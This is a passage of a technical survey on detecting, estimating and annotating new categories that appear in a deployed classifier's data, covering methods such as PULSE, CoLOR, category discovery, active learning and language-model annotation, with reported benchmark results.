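For example, suppose all inputs fall into three bins. Half of the old data are in the first bin and half are in the second. Of the current data, 40% are in the first bin, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. The discriminator gives an item in either of the first two bins a 44% chance of being current, and an item in the third bin a 100% chance. It therefore picks out the items in the third bin, even if the original classifier is confident about them.

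The discriminator learns any difference between the two piles, though. If a camera lens has become dirty, the discriminator can recognise current photographs by the dirt, whatever animal they show.

### Why the new category's share may be undetermined

Counting flagged items doesn't give the new category's share, because a detector misses some new items and flags some known ones. To estimate the share, researchers treat the current data as a mixture:

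P_T = (1 − a) × P_known + a × P_new

Here, a is the new category's share, P_known is the distribution of current inputs from the known classes, and P_new is the distribution of inputs from the new category. The operator can estimate P_T from the current data and, if the known classes haven't changed, P_known from the old data. But a and P_new are still unknown, and different combinations of the two can produce the same current data.

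The three bins show how. The table gives each group's contribution as a percentage of all traffic.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current data** | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| *If the new category is 20% of traffic:* | | | |
| Known classes (80%) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| New category (20%) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| *If the new category is 40% of traffic:* | | | |
| Known classes (60%) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| New category (40%) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

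In the first case, the new category lies wholly in the third bin. In the second, it is twice as common and spreads across the three bins in the proportions 25/25/50. Both cases fit the unlabelled data perfectly, and collecting more won't distinguish them because both predict the same data. But a detector that flags the third bin catches every new item in the first case and only half of them in the second.

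*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. Any explanation that fits the data will fit equally well if the share of every known class is multiplied by some number ρ between 0 and 1 and the items this frees up are counted as part of the new category. With ρ = 0.75, a new category of 20% becomes one of 40%. The new category must be at least 20% of traffic, because the known classes can't account for the third bin, but the data set no maximum below 100%.

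### Assumptions that determine the share

Garg and colleagues worked out which assumptions lead to a single answer. They require each known class to look the same as before and set conditions on where the new category overlaps with the known classes.

The operator can solve for the known classes' proportions only if a condition called weak positivity holds. It requires a region of inputs where the new category never appears and where no known class's distribution is a combination of the others'. Weak positivity is necessary but not sufficient. Garg and colleagues construct a case with two such regions that give different proportions.

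Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- Under strong positivity, every known class has some inputs that no other class produces, including the new category.
- Under separability, the new category doesn't overlap with the known classes at all, and no known class's distribution is a combination of the others'.

Suppose all the old data in the three-bin example belong to one known class, and the operator assumes that the new category never appears in the first bin. That bin held 50% of the old data and now holds 40% of the current data, so the known class must make up 40/50, or 80%, of traffic, and the new category the other 20%. With one known class, strong positivity means choosing the smallest share for the new category that fits the data. If the true share were 40%, this estimate would be half the correct value, and the operator could not detect the error from the unlabelled data.

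With many known classes, an operator could estimate each class's share separately and assign the remainder to the new category. Garg and colleagues found that the errors in these estimates add up and make the new category look much too rare. Their method, PULSE, solves one such problem instead of many:

1. Train a classifier on the old data and use it to estimate the known classes' current proportions relative to one another.
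2. Resample the old data to match those proportions.
3. Train a discriminator to separate the resampled old data from the current data, and estimate the new category's share.
4. Multiply the classifier's corrected probabilities by the discriminator's probability that the item is known. The remaining probability goes to the new category.

PULSE was tested on seven datasets, including photographs of skin diseases and microscope images of breast tissue. Its reported accuracy was 10 to 25% higher than that of general-purpose methods for new classes.

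### When the known classes change too

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, study the case where the known classes also look different. They prove that strong positivity is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, there are data that satisfy strong positivity and for which a perfect classifier exists, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%.

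In the three-bin example, this reasoning fails if the known class can shift between the first two bins, even if the new category still never appears in the first. If the known class still splits 50/50, the new category is 20% of traffic, as before. If the known class now splits 80/20, it makes up only half of the traffic, and the new category makes up the other half, spread 0/60/40 across the three bins. Both cases again fit the traffic, so the first bin's 40% no longer shows how common the known class is.

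Separability is still enough if a second assumption is added. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that a detector can separate the new category from the known classes without error, and that the known classes now produce only inputs they could have produced before. Everything in the first two bins then belongs to the known class, even if its distribution between them has changed, and everything in the third bin belongs to the new category. The second assumption rules out entirely new conditions for known classes. If a site gets its first snow and the training data contain no snow, foxes in the snow may land in the third bin too.

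The CoLOR method looks for a detector that flags as much of the current data as possible while flagging almost none of the old data. In the three-bin example, flagging the third bin catches 20% of current items and no old ones. Flagging the first bin as well would catch 60% of current items but also half of the old ones, so that option would be rejected. CoLOR trains several detectors at once, each with a different target for the share of current data to flag. It keeps the one that flags the most held-out current items while flagging fewer than 1% of held-out old items. The detectors share a network with the classifier for the known classes.

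A domain discriminator, by contrast, is penalised in training for every current item it fails to classify as current. When the new category is rare, most current items come from known classes, so the discriminator mainly learns how the known classes have changed. Chaudhari and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model with more parameters than training examples, that the discriminator's AUROC can fall below 50% while CoLOR's stays above 90%.

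The largest difference in their experiments came from photographs of scenes. The known classes were indoor scenes such as shops and workplaces, and the new category was a type of outdoor scene. The researchers also changed the mix of subtypes within each known class. The new category made up 7% of the current data on average.

| Method | AUPRC, known classes unchanged | AUPRC, known classes changed | AUROC, known classes changed |
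|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data only (ARPL) | 20% | 12% | 71% |
| PULSE | 20% | 15% | 73% |
| Domain discriminator | 100% | 54% | 91% |
| CoLOR | 99% | 91% | 98% |

The discriminator scored perfectly when the known classes stayed the same. Its AUROC of 91% after they changed still looks good, but its AUPRC reflects how many of the items it flagged would belong to known classes. PULSE did badly even without this change, so the change explains little of its poor result.

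CoLOR's lead was smaller on other data. Its AUPRC was 33% on CIFAR-100, against 24% for the best competing method, and 54% on Amazon product reviews, against 51%. Results varied by 14 to 18 points depending on the new category and the data split, so the lead on reviews could easily be noise. On CIFAR-100, PULSE did slightly better than CoLOR on a measure that combines detection with accuracy on the known classes.

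CoLOR also improved accuracy on the known classes in the scene photographs, reaching 83% compared with 72% for a model trained only on old data. With features from a larger pretrained network, the model trained only on old data reached 97%, and CoLOR added one point.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that the existing methods detected the new category much less well as it became rarer, while CoLOR's performance declined less. But the false alarms CoLOR allows still limit how rare a category it can usefully detect. In the invented classifier, flagging 1% of known items would produce 98 false alarms a week against at most 200 correct flags. In the Gorongosa images, the same rate would produce about 6,200 false alarms against 29 photographs of wild dogs and leopards. An operator can lower the limit on false alarms, but a detector can't learn much from 29 unlabelled examples among 600,000 images.

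### Allowing the new category to overlap with known ones

New categories often do overlap with known ones. For example, a new respiratory disease can produce the same symptoms as flu in many patients. Liu and colleagues allow for this by restricting the shape of the new category instead of its location. They take one known class as a baseline, with density f₀, and assume that every other class, including the new one, has a density of the form

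f_k(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

The operator chooses the list of features φ(x), and the method estimates the numbers α_k and β_k. The baseline can have any shape, so the model is semiparametric.

This assumption determines the share because the alternative explanations blend the true new category with items from known classes. A blend of densities of this form generally doesn't have that form, so the assumption rules it out. Liu and colleagues prove that only one set of shares then fits, if the classes are distinct. But since f₀ multiplies every density, no class can appear where the baseline class never does. The three-bin example violates this condition because only the new category appears in the third bin.

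The method starts with a guess at each class's share and computes the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to each class. It then uses those probabilities as weights to refit the model and update the shares, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. It also gives a confidence interval for each share, which PULSE does not.

Liu and colleagues tested the semiparametric method on a dataset of mobile phones in four price bands. They removed the most expensive band from the training data and made it 40% of the current data. The method estimated this share at 41.4%, with a 95% interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. That interval is about as narrow as an operator would get by labelling a random sample of 1,250 phones, the number in the current data. PULSE's estimate for the new category was slightly closer, at 38.8%, but it estimated the three known bands at 11%, 13% and 37% when each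 was 20%. On held-out phones, the semiparametric method classified 94.5% correctly and PULSE 78.9%.

This was a small test with 20 features and a very common new category. Liu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network's features as φ(x) for images, but leave problems with many features to future work. Without labelled examples of the new category, an operator also can't easily check whether it has the assumed form.

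### Grouping the new items

The methods described so far treat everything new as one category. If there may be several, the operator can try to group the new items, a task researchers call generalized category discovery. The method receives labelled examples of the known classes and unlabelled items from both known and new classes. It must assign each unlabelled item to a known class or a new group.

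Older methods cluster the items' features, usually with a version of k-means. The algorithm starts with a guessed centre for each group, assigns every unlabelled item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. Labelled items stay in their own class throughout. Newer methods such as SimGCD train a classifier with extra outputs for the new categories. Labelled examples train the outputs for known categories, and the model's own predictions are used to train the extra ones, for instance by training the model to give two altered copies of an image the same output.

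Joint training tends to draw new items towards the known classes because labelled examples give a stronger and more consistent training signal. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, measured how much of the new items' features lay along the main directions of the known classes. For SelEx, a clustering method, the share on bird photographs was 59%, and it fell to 45% when they added EAGC, which weakens the part of each update that pushes unlabelled items in those directions.

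Adding EAGC to SelEx raised accuracy on new categories from 72.8% to 87.9% for bird species and from 53.3% to 65.7% for aircraft models, but lowered it from 76.3% to 69.7% on CIFAR-100. With features from DINOv2, a stronger pretrained network, the combination reached 92.9% on new bird species and 86.5% on new aircraft models.

These figures use the field's standard scoring method. A spare output has no name, so researchers match outputs to true categories in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* that this matching can also rename the known outputs, which already have fixed meanings. In their example, a model sends 46 items of a new category to a known class's output and 44 items of that known class to a spare output. It gets only 12 other items right. Swapping the two outputs' names raises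 the number of items counted as correct from 12 to 90.

Wang, Xu and colleagues rescored existing methods, keeping the names of the outputs for known categories fixed. The table shows their results for SimGCD with features from CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model.

| Dataset | New categories, standard scoring | New categories, names fixed | Known classes, names fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 94.8% |
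| ImageNet-100 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| Birds (CUB) | 65.1% | 64.4% | 76.1% |
| Cars | 64.1% | 59.4% | 89.0% |
| Aircraft | 53.6% | 53.4% | 59.5% |
| Plant specimens (Herbarium 19) | 38.3% | 12.6% | 77.3% |

The correction made little difference on most datasets but a very large one on dried plant specimens, where many species look alike. On that dataset, it moved SimGCD with CLIP features from second place to last of seven, and another method from sixth to first.

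Wang, Xu and colleagues then trained the same model to assign the right total probability to the new categories and to keep the spare outputs distinct from one another. Accuracy on new plant species rose from 12.6% to 43.6%, but accuracy on known species fell from 77.3% to 57.9%. This training also needs an estimate of the share of unlabelled items that belong to known categories. When the researchers estimated that share automatically, they got 63% instead of the true figure of about 35%, and accuracy on new species reached only 32.7%.

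Detecting and grouping new categories is likely to be harder in deployment than in these benchmarks. In the bird dataset, half of the 200 species are new, and they make up about two-thirds of the unlabelled images. A category that makes up 2% of traffic gives a clustering method far fewer examples to work with. The pretrained networks may also have been trained on the supposedly new categories, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that only the developers can check this when a model's training data aren't public.

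Most of these tests also supply the number of categories in advance, an assumption stated in *MedXplore* (2026), a study of medical images. When Wang, Xu and colleagues estimated the number instead, they got 112 or 131 new bird species, depending on the features, when there were 100, and 132 or 136 new car models when there were 98. Compared with runs that used the true number, accuracy on new categories ranged from about 3 points lower to 6 points higher, so the extra clusters did not consistently reduce accuracy. An operator would still have to work out which clusters to merge.

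### What a cluster still lacks

Clustering groups unlabelled examples but doesn't identify the category each group represents. Benchmark scores don't reflect this limitation because researchers use the true labels to match clusters with categories. An operator who receives "cluster 11" can route its members to a separate queue, but doesn't know whether they are a dangerous new malware family or a harmless software update.

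The new category's boundary may not suit the operator's purpose either. CIFAR-100 has two sets of labels for the same photographs, one with 100 classes and one with 20 broader groups. *LevelFirst* (2026) points out that methods for estimating the number of clusters give the same number for both, because they use only the images. It instead shows the user a tree of suggested names and lets them choose broad or narrow ones for each branch.

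The same items can be grouped by different attributes as well as at different levels of detail. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) describes Clevr-4, a set of images that people can group equally well by shape, texture, colour or number of objects. Ordinary clustering returns only one grouping, which for wildlife photographs could be by day and night instead of by species.

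A distinct cluster does not prove that its members form one category. *Guaranteed Recovery of Unambiguous Clusters* (2025) shows that the same data can often be grouped in several ways that all pass a formal test of separation. On the plant specimens, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that several new species formed distinct clusters in a plot of the features from two methods, yet those methods were only about 17% accurate on new species.

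Automatic updating makes such mistakes harder to notice. SCIL stores flagged items until a buffer fills up, then adds a class for them. It tries to correct unreliable pseudo-labels first, but it doesn't test whether the buffer contains more than one new category. If two new kinds of fault appear in a factory at the same time, SCIL may add a single class for both. The buffer could also fill with examples of a familiar fault recorded by a replacement sensor, and SCIL would then add an unnecessary class. A person who knows the equipment could often recognize either mistake from a few examples.

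## Collecting and annotating examples of the new category

To turn a cluster of unfamiliar items into training data, someone has to examine them, decide what they are and write a rule that other annotators can apply. The operator then needs enough labelled examples to train on and a separate set to test on. When the category is rare, finding these examples takes the most work.

### Confirming and defining the category

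A person first has to confirm that the cluster is a new category. Detectors rely on new items being more abnormal than odd members of known classes, and Zhou points out that where they are not, the two can be almost impossible to separate. Looking at 20 or 30 items from different parts of the cluster should help the person decide whether the category is new.

A new category may be real but not worth adding to the classifier. *Continual Rare-Class Recognition with Emerging Novel Subclasses* (Nguyen, Wang and Akoglu, 2019) describes a system for streams such as social-media posts that might signal a risk to a company. One classifier separates risky posts from the rest, and the system looks for new types only among the risky ones. Annotators therefore don't spend time on categories that nobody will act on, but the system will miss a new kind of risk if the first classifier labels it harmless.

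*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a template for the written rule: a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs, negative clarifications of what doesn't, and examples of both. The paper illustrates it with BFRS, a dataset of news reports about political violence in Pakistan. BFRS defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent. Under the clarification, neither group can be a state force. Under the negative clarification, a clash between students and police is labeled "violent political demonstration" instead.

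Adding a category also means revising the definitions of related categories. BFRS has a separate class for assassinations by drone, and Halterman and Keith note that a language model shown only the definition of assassination might apply it to a drone strike. Whoever adds the drone class has to tell annotators that drone strikes no longer belong in the assassination class.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) shows how to find faults in annotation rules before large-scale annotation. Tai and Li had a language model apply the BFRS rules to 573 already labeled reports and looked for the classes it confused. For each pattern of confusion, a person reads five to ten reports and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the existing label is doubtful, the rule is unclear, or the case needs a decision that the definition doesn't settle. Rules are rewritten only if they are unclear.

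The model correctly classified 42% of the reports labelled "other" and misclassified another 30% as assassinations. The rule for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li changed the rule to require some sign that the killer had done so, and they added positive conditions for "other". On 1,045 fresh reports, the F1 score for "other" (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Catch-all classes deserve this attention because annotators may already have been putting examples of the new category in them.

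### What 300 examples cost

In the invented classifier, the new category makes up 2% of 10,000 items a week. Suppose the operator wants 300 examples of it and pays a dollar for each item an annotator checks. The operator could have annotators review a random sample or only the items that a novelty detector flags. The detector has 40% precision and 60% recall, so it flags 300 items a week, of which 120 belong to the new category.

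| | Random review | Flagged items only |
|---|---|---|
| Items to review | 15,000 | 750 |
| Cost | $15,000 | $750 |
| Weeks of traffic needed | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| New items in that traffic | 300 | 500 |
| New items no annotator sees | 0 | 200 |

The detector saves $14,250 but adds a week, during which the old classifier mislabels another 200 items. An operator who has stored earlier traffic can run the detector over it and avoid the wait. Annotation is quick either way if the items are easy. At the pace Miao and colleagues estimate for wildlife images, one expert would take three days to annotate 15,000 items and a little over an hour for 750.

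Both options become impractical for rarer categories. If the new category makes up 0.2% of traffic, random review requires 150,000 items and 15 weeks. If a detector still caught 60% of items in the new category and flagged items in known categories at the same rate as before, only 6% of the items it flagged would belong to the new category. Reviewers would need to check about 4,900 flagged items over 25 weeks.

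The 300 examples collected for $750 leave out the 200 new items that the detector missed. The missed items are unlikely to be a random sample, because a detector tends to miss the new items that look most like known classes. If it catches wild dogs by day and misses them at night, the training set will contain only daytime dogs, and the updated classifier may keep labeling nighttime wild dogs as hyenas. Only 80 of the 9,700 unflagged items each week are new, so finding 30 of them by random review would cost about $3,600, almost five times as much as the original 300 examples.

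### Choosing which items to annotate

In active learning, the operator trains a model on the labels collected so far, uses it to choose the next batch of examples, has people label that batch, and repeats until the budget is spent. Active learning methods differ mainly in how they choose each batch.

Uncertainty sampling picks the items on which the model is least confident. This works when the model's mistakes lie near the boundary between classes, but examples of a new category may lie far from it. If the classifier gives a photograph of a wild dog a 97% chance of being a hyena, the photograph ranks behind thousands of blurred photographs of antelopes, and annotators never see it.

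Diversity methods instead select items unlike those already labelled. Core-set selection repeatedly takes the item farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled items, then picks the items this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled.

Operators can also sample by cluster. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) cluster items by their features and by the model's confidence. They then sample more from clusters where reviewers have found errors, while still trying the others. Because confident predictions form their own clusters, this method can find mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses.

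If the operator has one confirmed example, the simplest approach is to look at the items most similar to it. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, considered only the nearest neighbours of already labelled items when choosing what to label next. They got similar precision and recall to a search of the whole collection, with up to 1,000 times less computation for selection. The approach will probably work less well if the first example is unrepresentative, because its neighbours will be too.

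Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested what happens when the first examples cover only part of a category. Keyword searches often produce such partial coverage. For instance, news articles found by searching for "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of contraception. The items a detector flags can be skewed in the same way.

The harder of Silcock and Löwe's two tasks was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of 31,587 comments. Each run began with 50 examples, all directed at Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the category. Ten rounds of 100 labels followed, bringing the total to 1,100. Silcock and Löwe then measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the final classifier recognised, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

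| Selection method | Recall, religions missing from the start | Recall, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Core-set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection. The classifier predicted with high confidence that attacks on other religions were outside the category, so uncertainty sampling rarely selected them for annotation. Discriminative selection found 101 further examples, 94 of them about the missing religions. But precision stayed below 20% for every method, so none of these classifiers would be much use alone.

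The result was different on the easier task, where the category combined world news and sports news and made up 1% of articles. The starting examples were all world news. With least-confidence sampling, the classifier ended up recognising 90% of the sports articles, compared with 56% with random selection, and had the highest F1 of any method. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier could already separate this category well, so a few sports articles were enough for it to learn the rest.

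Discriminative selection did poorly in another experiment. In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) searched image collections starting from one example of the wanted class and five images of other things. A user labelled up to 250 images, ten per round. Zaher and colleagues divided each class into up to 32 clusters and counted how many the search reached. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, discriminative selection reached 10% of the clusters and core-set selection 9%, which was no better than random. Choosing the most ambiguous images reached 90%.

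Their own method reached 95%. It first takes images that the model places just inside the wanted class, then those it places there with more confidence, and takes images from outside the boundary only if the batch isn't full. This avoids using most of the labels on near misses. On 300,000 plant photographs, where half the species each made up 0.01% of the images or less, it reached 68% of the clusters, about the same as selecting by ambiguity alone.

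The two studies probably reached different results because their categories differ. A strong pretrained network puts most pictures of one species close together, so a single example helps to find the others. Hate speech against different religions is more scattered, and a model trained on only one part of it is poor at finding the rest. An operator won't know in advance which case applies. It seems sensible to begin with likely members near the confirmed examples and keep part of the budget for items unlike anything labelled so far, although neither study tested that combination.

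### Measuring agreement between annotators

Two people should label some of the same items independently, and the operator should not judge them by raw agreement. If each of them marks 2% of items as new at random, they will agree on 96% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 98% of 10,000 items, and each assigns 200 items to the new category. Only 100 items are in both sets of 200, so kappa is 0.49.

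Written rules can also work much worse for outside coders than for the people who developed them. Tai and Li cite a scheme for coding politicians' statements about who deserves credit or blame for the results of EU summits. Coders who had trained together reached an agreement of 0.78 on a similar scale, while independent coders using only the published rules reached about 0.43. The original team had apparently relied on some rules it never wrote down, so an operator should have somebody who did not help write the definition try it.

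Majority voting removes annotators' occasional mistakes. *ShadowWolf* (Dede and Förster, 2025) has volunteers without special training vote on whether a camera-trap image shows a wolf, and retrains its model on the results. But voting can't correct a misunderstanding that all the annotators share. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates annotation rules that omit the instruction to exclude violent events from protests. The simulated human annotators and language models both include the violent events, so comparing their labels would not reveal the mistake.

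### A test set that the detector did not choose

An operator who tests the updated classifier only on flagged items will overestimate its recall on the new category. Suppose the detector flags 60% of new items, and the classifier recognises 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its recall is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40%, or 73%, but a test set of flagged items will show 95%.

The test items therefore have to come from the whole stream, and the operator should set them aside before any training. A random sample of 1,000 items contains about 20 from the new category. If the classifier recognises 16 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Narrowing the margin to 8 points requires labelling 5,000 items, which costs $5,000, several times the price of the training examples. The same sample also provides thousands of known-class items for measuring forgetting.

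Sampling can be uneven if the operator knows each item's chance of selection and no chance is zero. For example, annotators could check every flagged item and a random fifth of the rest, then count each item in that fifth five times.

Dede and Förster keep a reference set of 1,140 hand-labelled images taken at different times of day and in different weather, and accept a new model only if it does better on that set. But their cameras stood in wolf enclosures, and 952 of the images contain a wolf. A set like that can be used to compare how well two models find wolves, but is of little use for estimating false alarms in a forest where wolves are rare.

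### Language models as annotators

A language model can screen far more items than people have time to read. Suppose one screens all 15,000 items in the running example, correctly flags 90% of those in the new category and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. People would then check about 1,000 flagged items and find 270 examples, in 1.5 weeks instead of 2.5. This depends on the model applying the operator's definition of a category that may not have been in its training data.

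Current models are good at following a definition they can see. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8% of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, did so in 63%.

The errors occur when the definition is missing. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about the vocabulary of an invented trading desk and restaurant group, and left out the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 4.2% of the questions wrong when words had their usual meaning, 12.7% when the words were made up, and 36.5% when they were common words with a special meaning. A familiar category name may therefore be riskier than an obvious code word if the definition is missing from the prompt.

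These errors are hard to detect from the model's own behaviour. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer every time for 41% of those it had first got wrong. On redefined common words, its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at identifying its errors. A second model is also a weak check. DeepSeek failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if the two models' errors were independent.

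Supplying the real definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, while asking it to write one from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%. In commercial contracts, the real definition fixed only about half of the errors, so checking is still necessary.

Models have even more trouble with things that appeared after their training. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, found that proprietary models could define 34.7% of words coined before their training data ended and 11.1% of those coined later. Giving the models one sentence that used the word raised scores by about 20 points. A malware family that first appeared last month poses a similar problem, which is a good reason to include confirmed examples in the prompt along with the definition.

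Studies of annotation itself mostly use older or smaller models. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four such models label political events using 15 categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for boundary cases raised the average F1 across categories from 0.46 to 0.63, but reversing the order of the categories in the prompt changed 21% of the labels. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) found that extra instructions or examples corrected only 35% of nine models' initial errors in labelling toxic comments. Supplying a definition from the wrong dataset changed the models' labels but not their confidence.

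Definitions do have some influence on a model's labels. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested three models on six concepts and found that switching to a competing definition changed more labels, on average, than rewording the original. An operator can run this check, and reverse the order of the categories, before paying for human labels. To measure the error rate on the new category, the operator still has to compare the model's labels with careful human ones.

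### Training images built from a name

Sometimes the operator can avoid collecting examples from the stream altogether. Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, built a camera-trap system that needs only the name of a new species. A small classifier runs on a device at the site, with a second output that flags animals outside its current list. The rest is automatic:

1. The device uploads a flagged photograph, and GPT-5 names the species.
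2. Scout downloads up to 250 photographs of that species from iNaturalist, a public website for wildlife observations.
3. Other models find the animal in each photograph and cut it out.
4. Scout pastes the animals onto empty frames from the same camera, matched by time of day.
5. It trains a new classifier on these composite images and sends it to the device.

Rastikerdar and colleagues replayed the images from 30 camera locations in the Serengeti, Nkhotakota in Malawi, and New Hampshire. The classifiers started with the ten most frequent species in each region.

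| Accuracy | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout, ten initial species | 78.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Scout, other species | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 on every image, ten initial species | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 on every image, other species | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |

Classifiers with a fixed list of species scored zero on species outside it, while Scout correctly classified more than half of those images without any human labels. However, GPT-5's answer replaces the device's own whenever the device uploads a photograph, so the scores don't separately measure how well the composite images work as training data.

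Part of the remaining error comes from GPT-5, which was much less accurate on the less frequent species. Newer models may do better. A wrong name could do more damage than a single wrong label, because Scout would then download pictures of the wrong animal and train on them. The detector also limits the system. In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered appeared 20 times on average, compared with 3 times for those it missed.

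A broad public classifier may already have a label for the new category. SpeciesNet, which has more than 2,000 labels, scored 78.2% on the other species in New Hampshire, well above Scout, although its training data may have included some of those images. At Nkhotakota, which was not in its training data, it scored only 44%.

Operators can also generate the examples. *Lacking Data?* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on artificial images of muskoxen found over 80% of the animals in real ones. *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) trained a classifier on artificial pictures of animals with hair loss or poor body condition, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on 70 real photographs. Only 25 of those photographs showed a suspected health problem. They came from online forums and the healthy ones came from a research collection, so the classifier may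 have benefited from differences between the two sources.

All of these methods require someone to already have pictures of the category or know what it looks like. Wild dogs were new to one classifier in Gorongosa, but many photographs of them are available online. This isn't the case for a new disease or a fault in a proprietary machine, so the first real examples have to come from the operator's own data.

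### Members of the new category in old data

Some examples may already be in the training set under another label. Zhou notes that this can happen when the recorded features don't reveal the difference. For instance, a laboratory test might reveal a new disease that shares flu's symptoms. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, propose a way to search for such cases. A model that can decline to answer picks out doubtful items, and the operator collects more features for them to check whether any belong to a hidden class.

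These old labels contradict the new ones. If the training set has 60 members of the new category labelled as a known class, and the operator adds 300 correctly labelled examples, one in six examples of the category has the wrong label. A low-effort remedy is to train a first version of the updated classifier, run it over the old training data and have a person review whatever it assigns to the new category. This finds only the old items that resemble the new examples, so it misses the same kinds of items that the detector misses.

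*Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) found that labelling new data under a revised list of classes worked better than relabelling old data. In that study, however, the new classes subdivide the old ones, so the old labels are still correct but less specific. The comparison also leaves out the cost of obtaining new data, which is most of the expense for a rare category. Sixty examples recovered from the archive would be a fifth of the 300 the operator wanted.

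The old test set needs the same review. If it contains examples of the new category under a known label, an updated classifier that labels them correctly will be marked wrong and will appear to have become less accurate on the known class.

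## What labels gain over label-free adaptation: direct comparisons

Researchers can measure what labels add by training on the same current data with and without them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran an early large comparison of this kind in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They took eight datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, for instance because the images come from another hospital or a later year, and added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to create WILDS 2.0. For four of the datasets they also had true labels for the extra examples, so they could train an ordinary model on the original and extra examples with all their labels.

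The table shows results under the new conditions, in per cent. Ordinary training uses only the original labelled data.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Best label-free method | Extra data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Camera traps, average F1 across species | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Online comments, accuracy on the worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
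| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Tumour slides, average accuracy | 82.0 | 91.4 | not tested |

### Where labels helped most

The satellite classifier identifies the type of building or land use in an image. It was trained on labelled images from before 2013 and tested on more recent ones. Noisy Student, the best label-free method, trains a model on the labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label extra unlabelled images, then trains a new model on both sets and repeats. It gained 3 points, while training with true labels for the same extra images gained 24. Four other label-free methods, including plain pseudo-labelling, scored slightly below ordinary training.

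On the camera traps, no label-free method helped. The extra images came from 3,215 cameras, none of which were test cameras, so the methods could not adapt to the test sites. Labels for those same images, about 819,000 in all, still raised the score by almost 12 points. Labeling them would take one expert roughly 160 working days at the pace Miao and colleagues estimate.

The label-free methods also benefited from some labels. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings using a labelled validation set that had shifted away from the training data. An operator with no labels for current data can't do this and would probably get worse results.

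### Where labels helped less

Label-free training can work well when the conditions suit it, as it did on the tumour slides. The task is to classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and slides from different hospitals can differ in colour because technicians stain them differently. The best method, SwAV, first trains the network on unlabelled patches from the new hospital to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster. The network then learns the classes from the original labelled slides.

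SwAV raised accuracy at the new hospital from 82.0% to 91.4%, close to the 92.3% it reached at the hospitals in the training data. New labels could have done little to narrow the remaining gap, although they might have raised accuracy at both the new and the original hospitals. Other label-free methods did badly on the same slides. Plain pseudo-labelling, for example, lowered accuracy at the new hospital from 82.0% to 67.7%.

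On text, even training with labels improved results by only 2 to 3 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest the gain was small because the text tests measure accuracy on the groups where the model does worst, which ordinary training can neglect even with plenty of labelled data.

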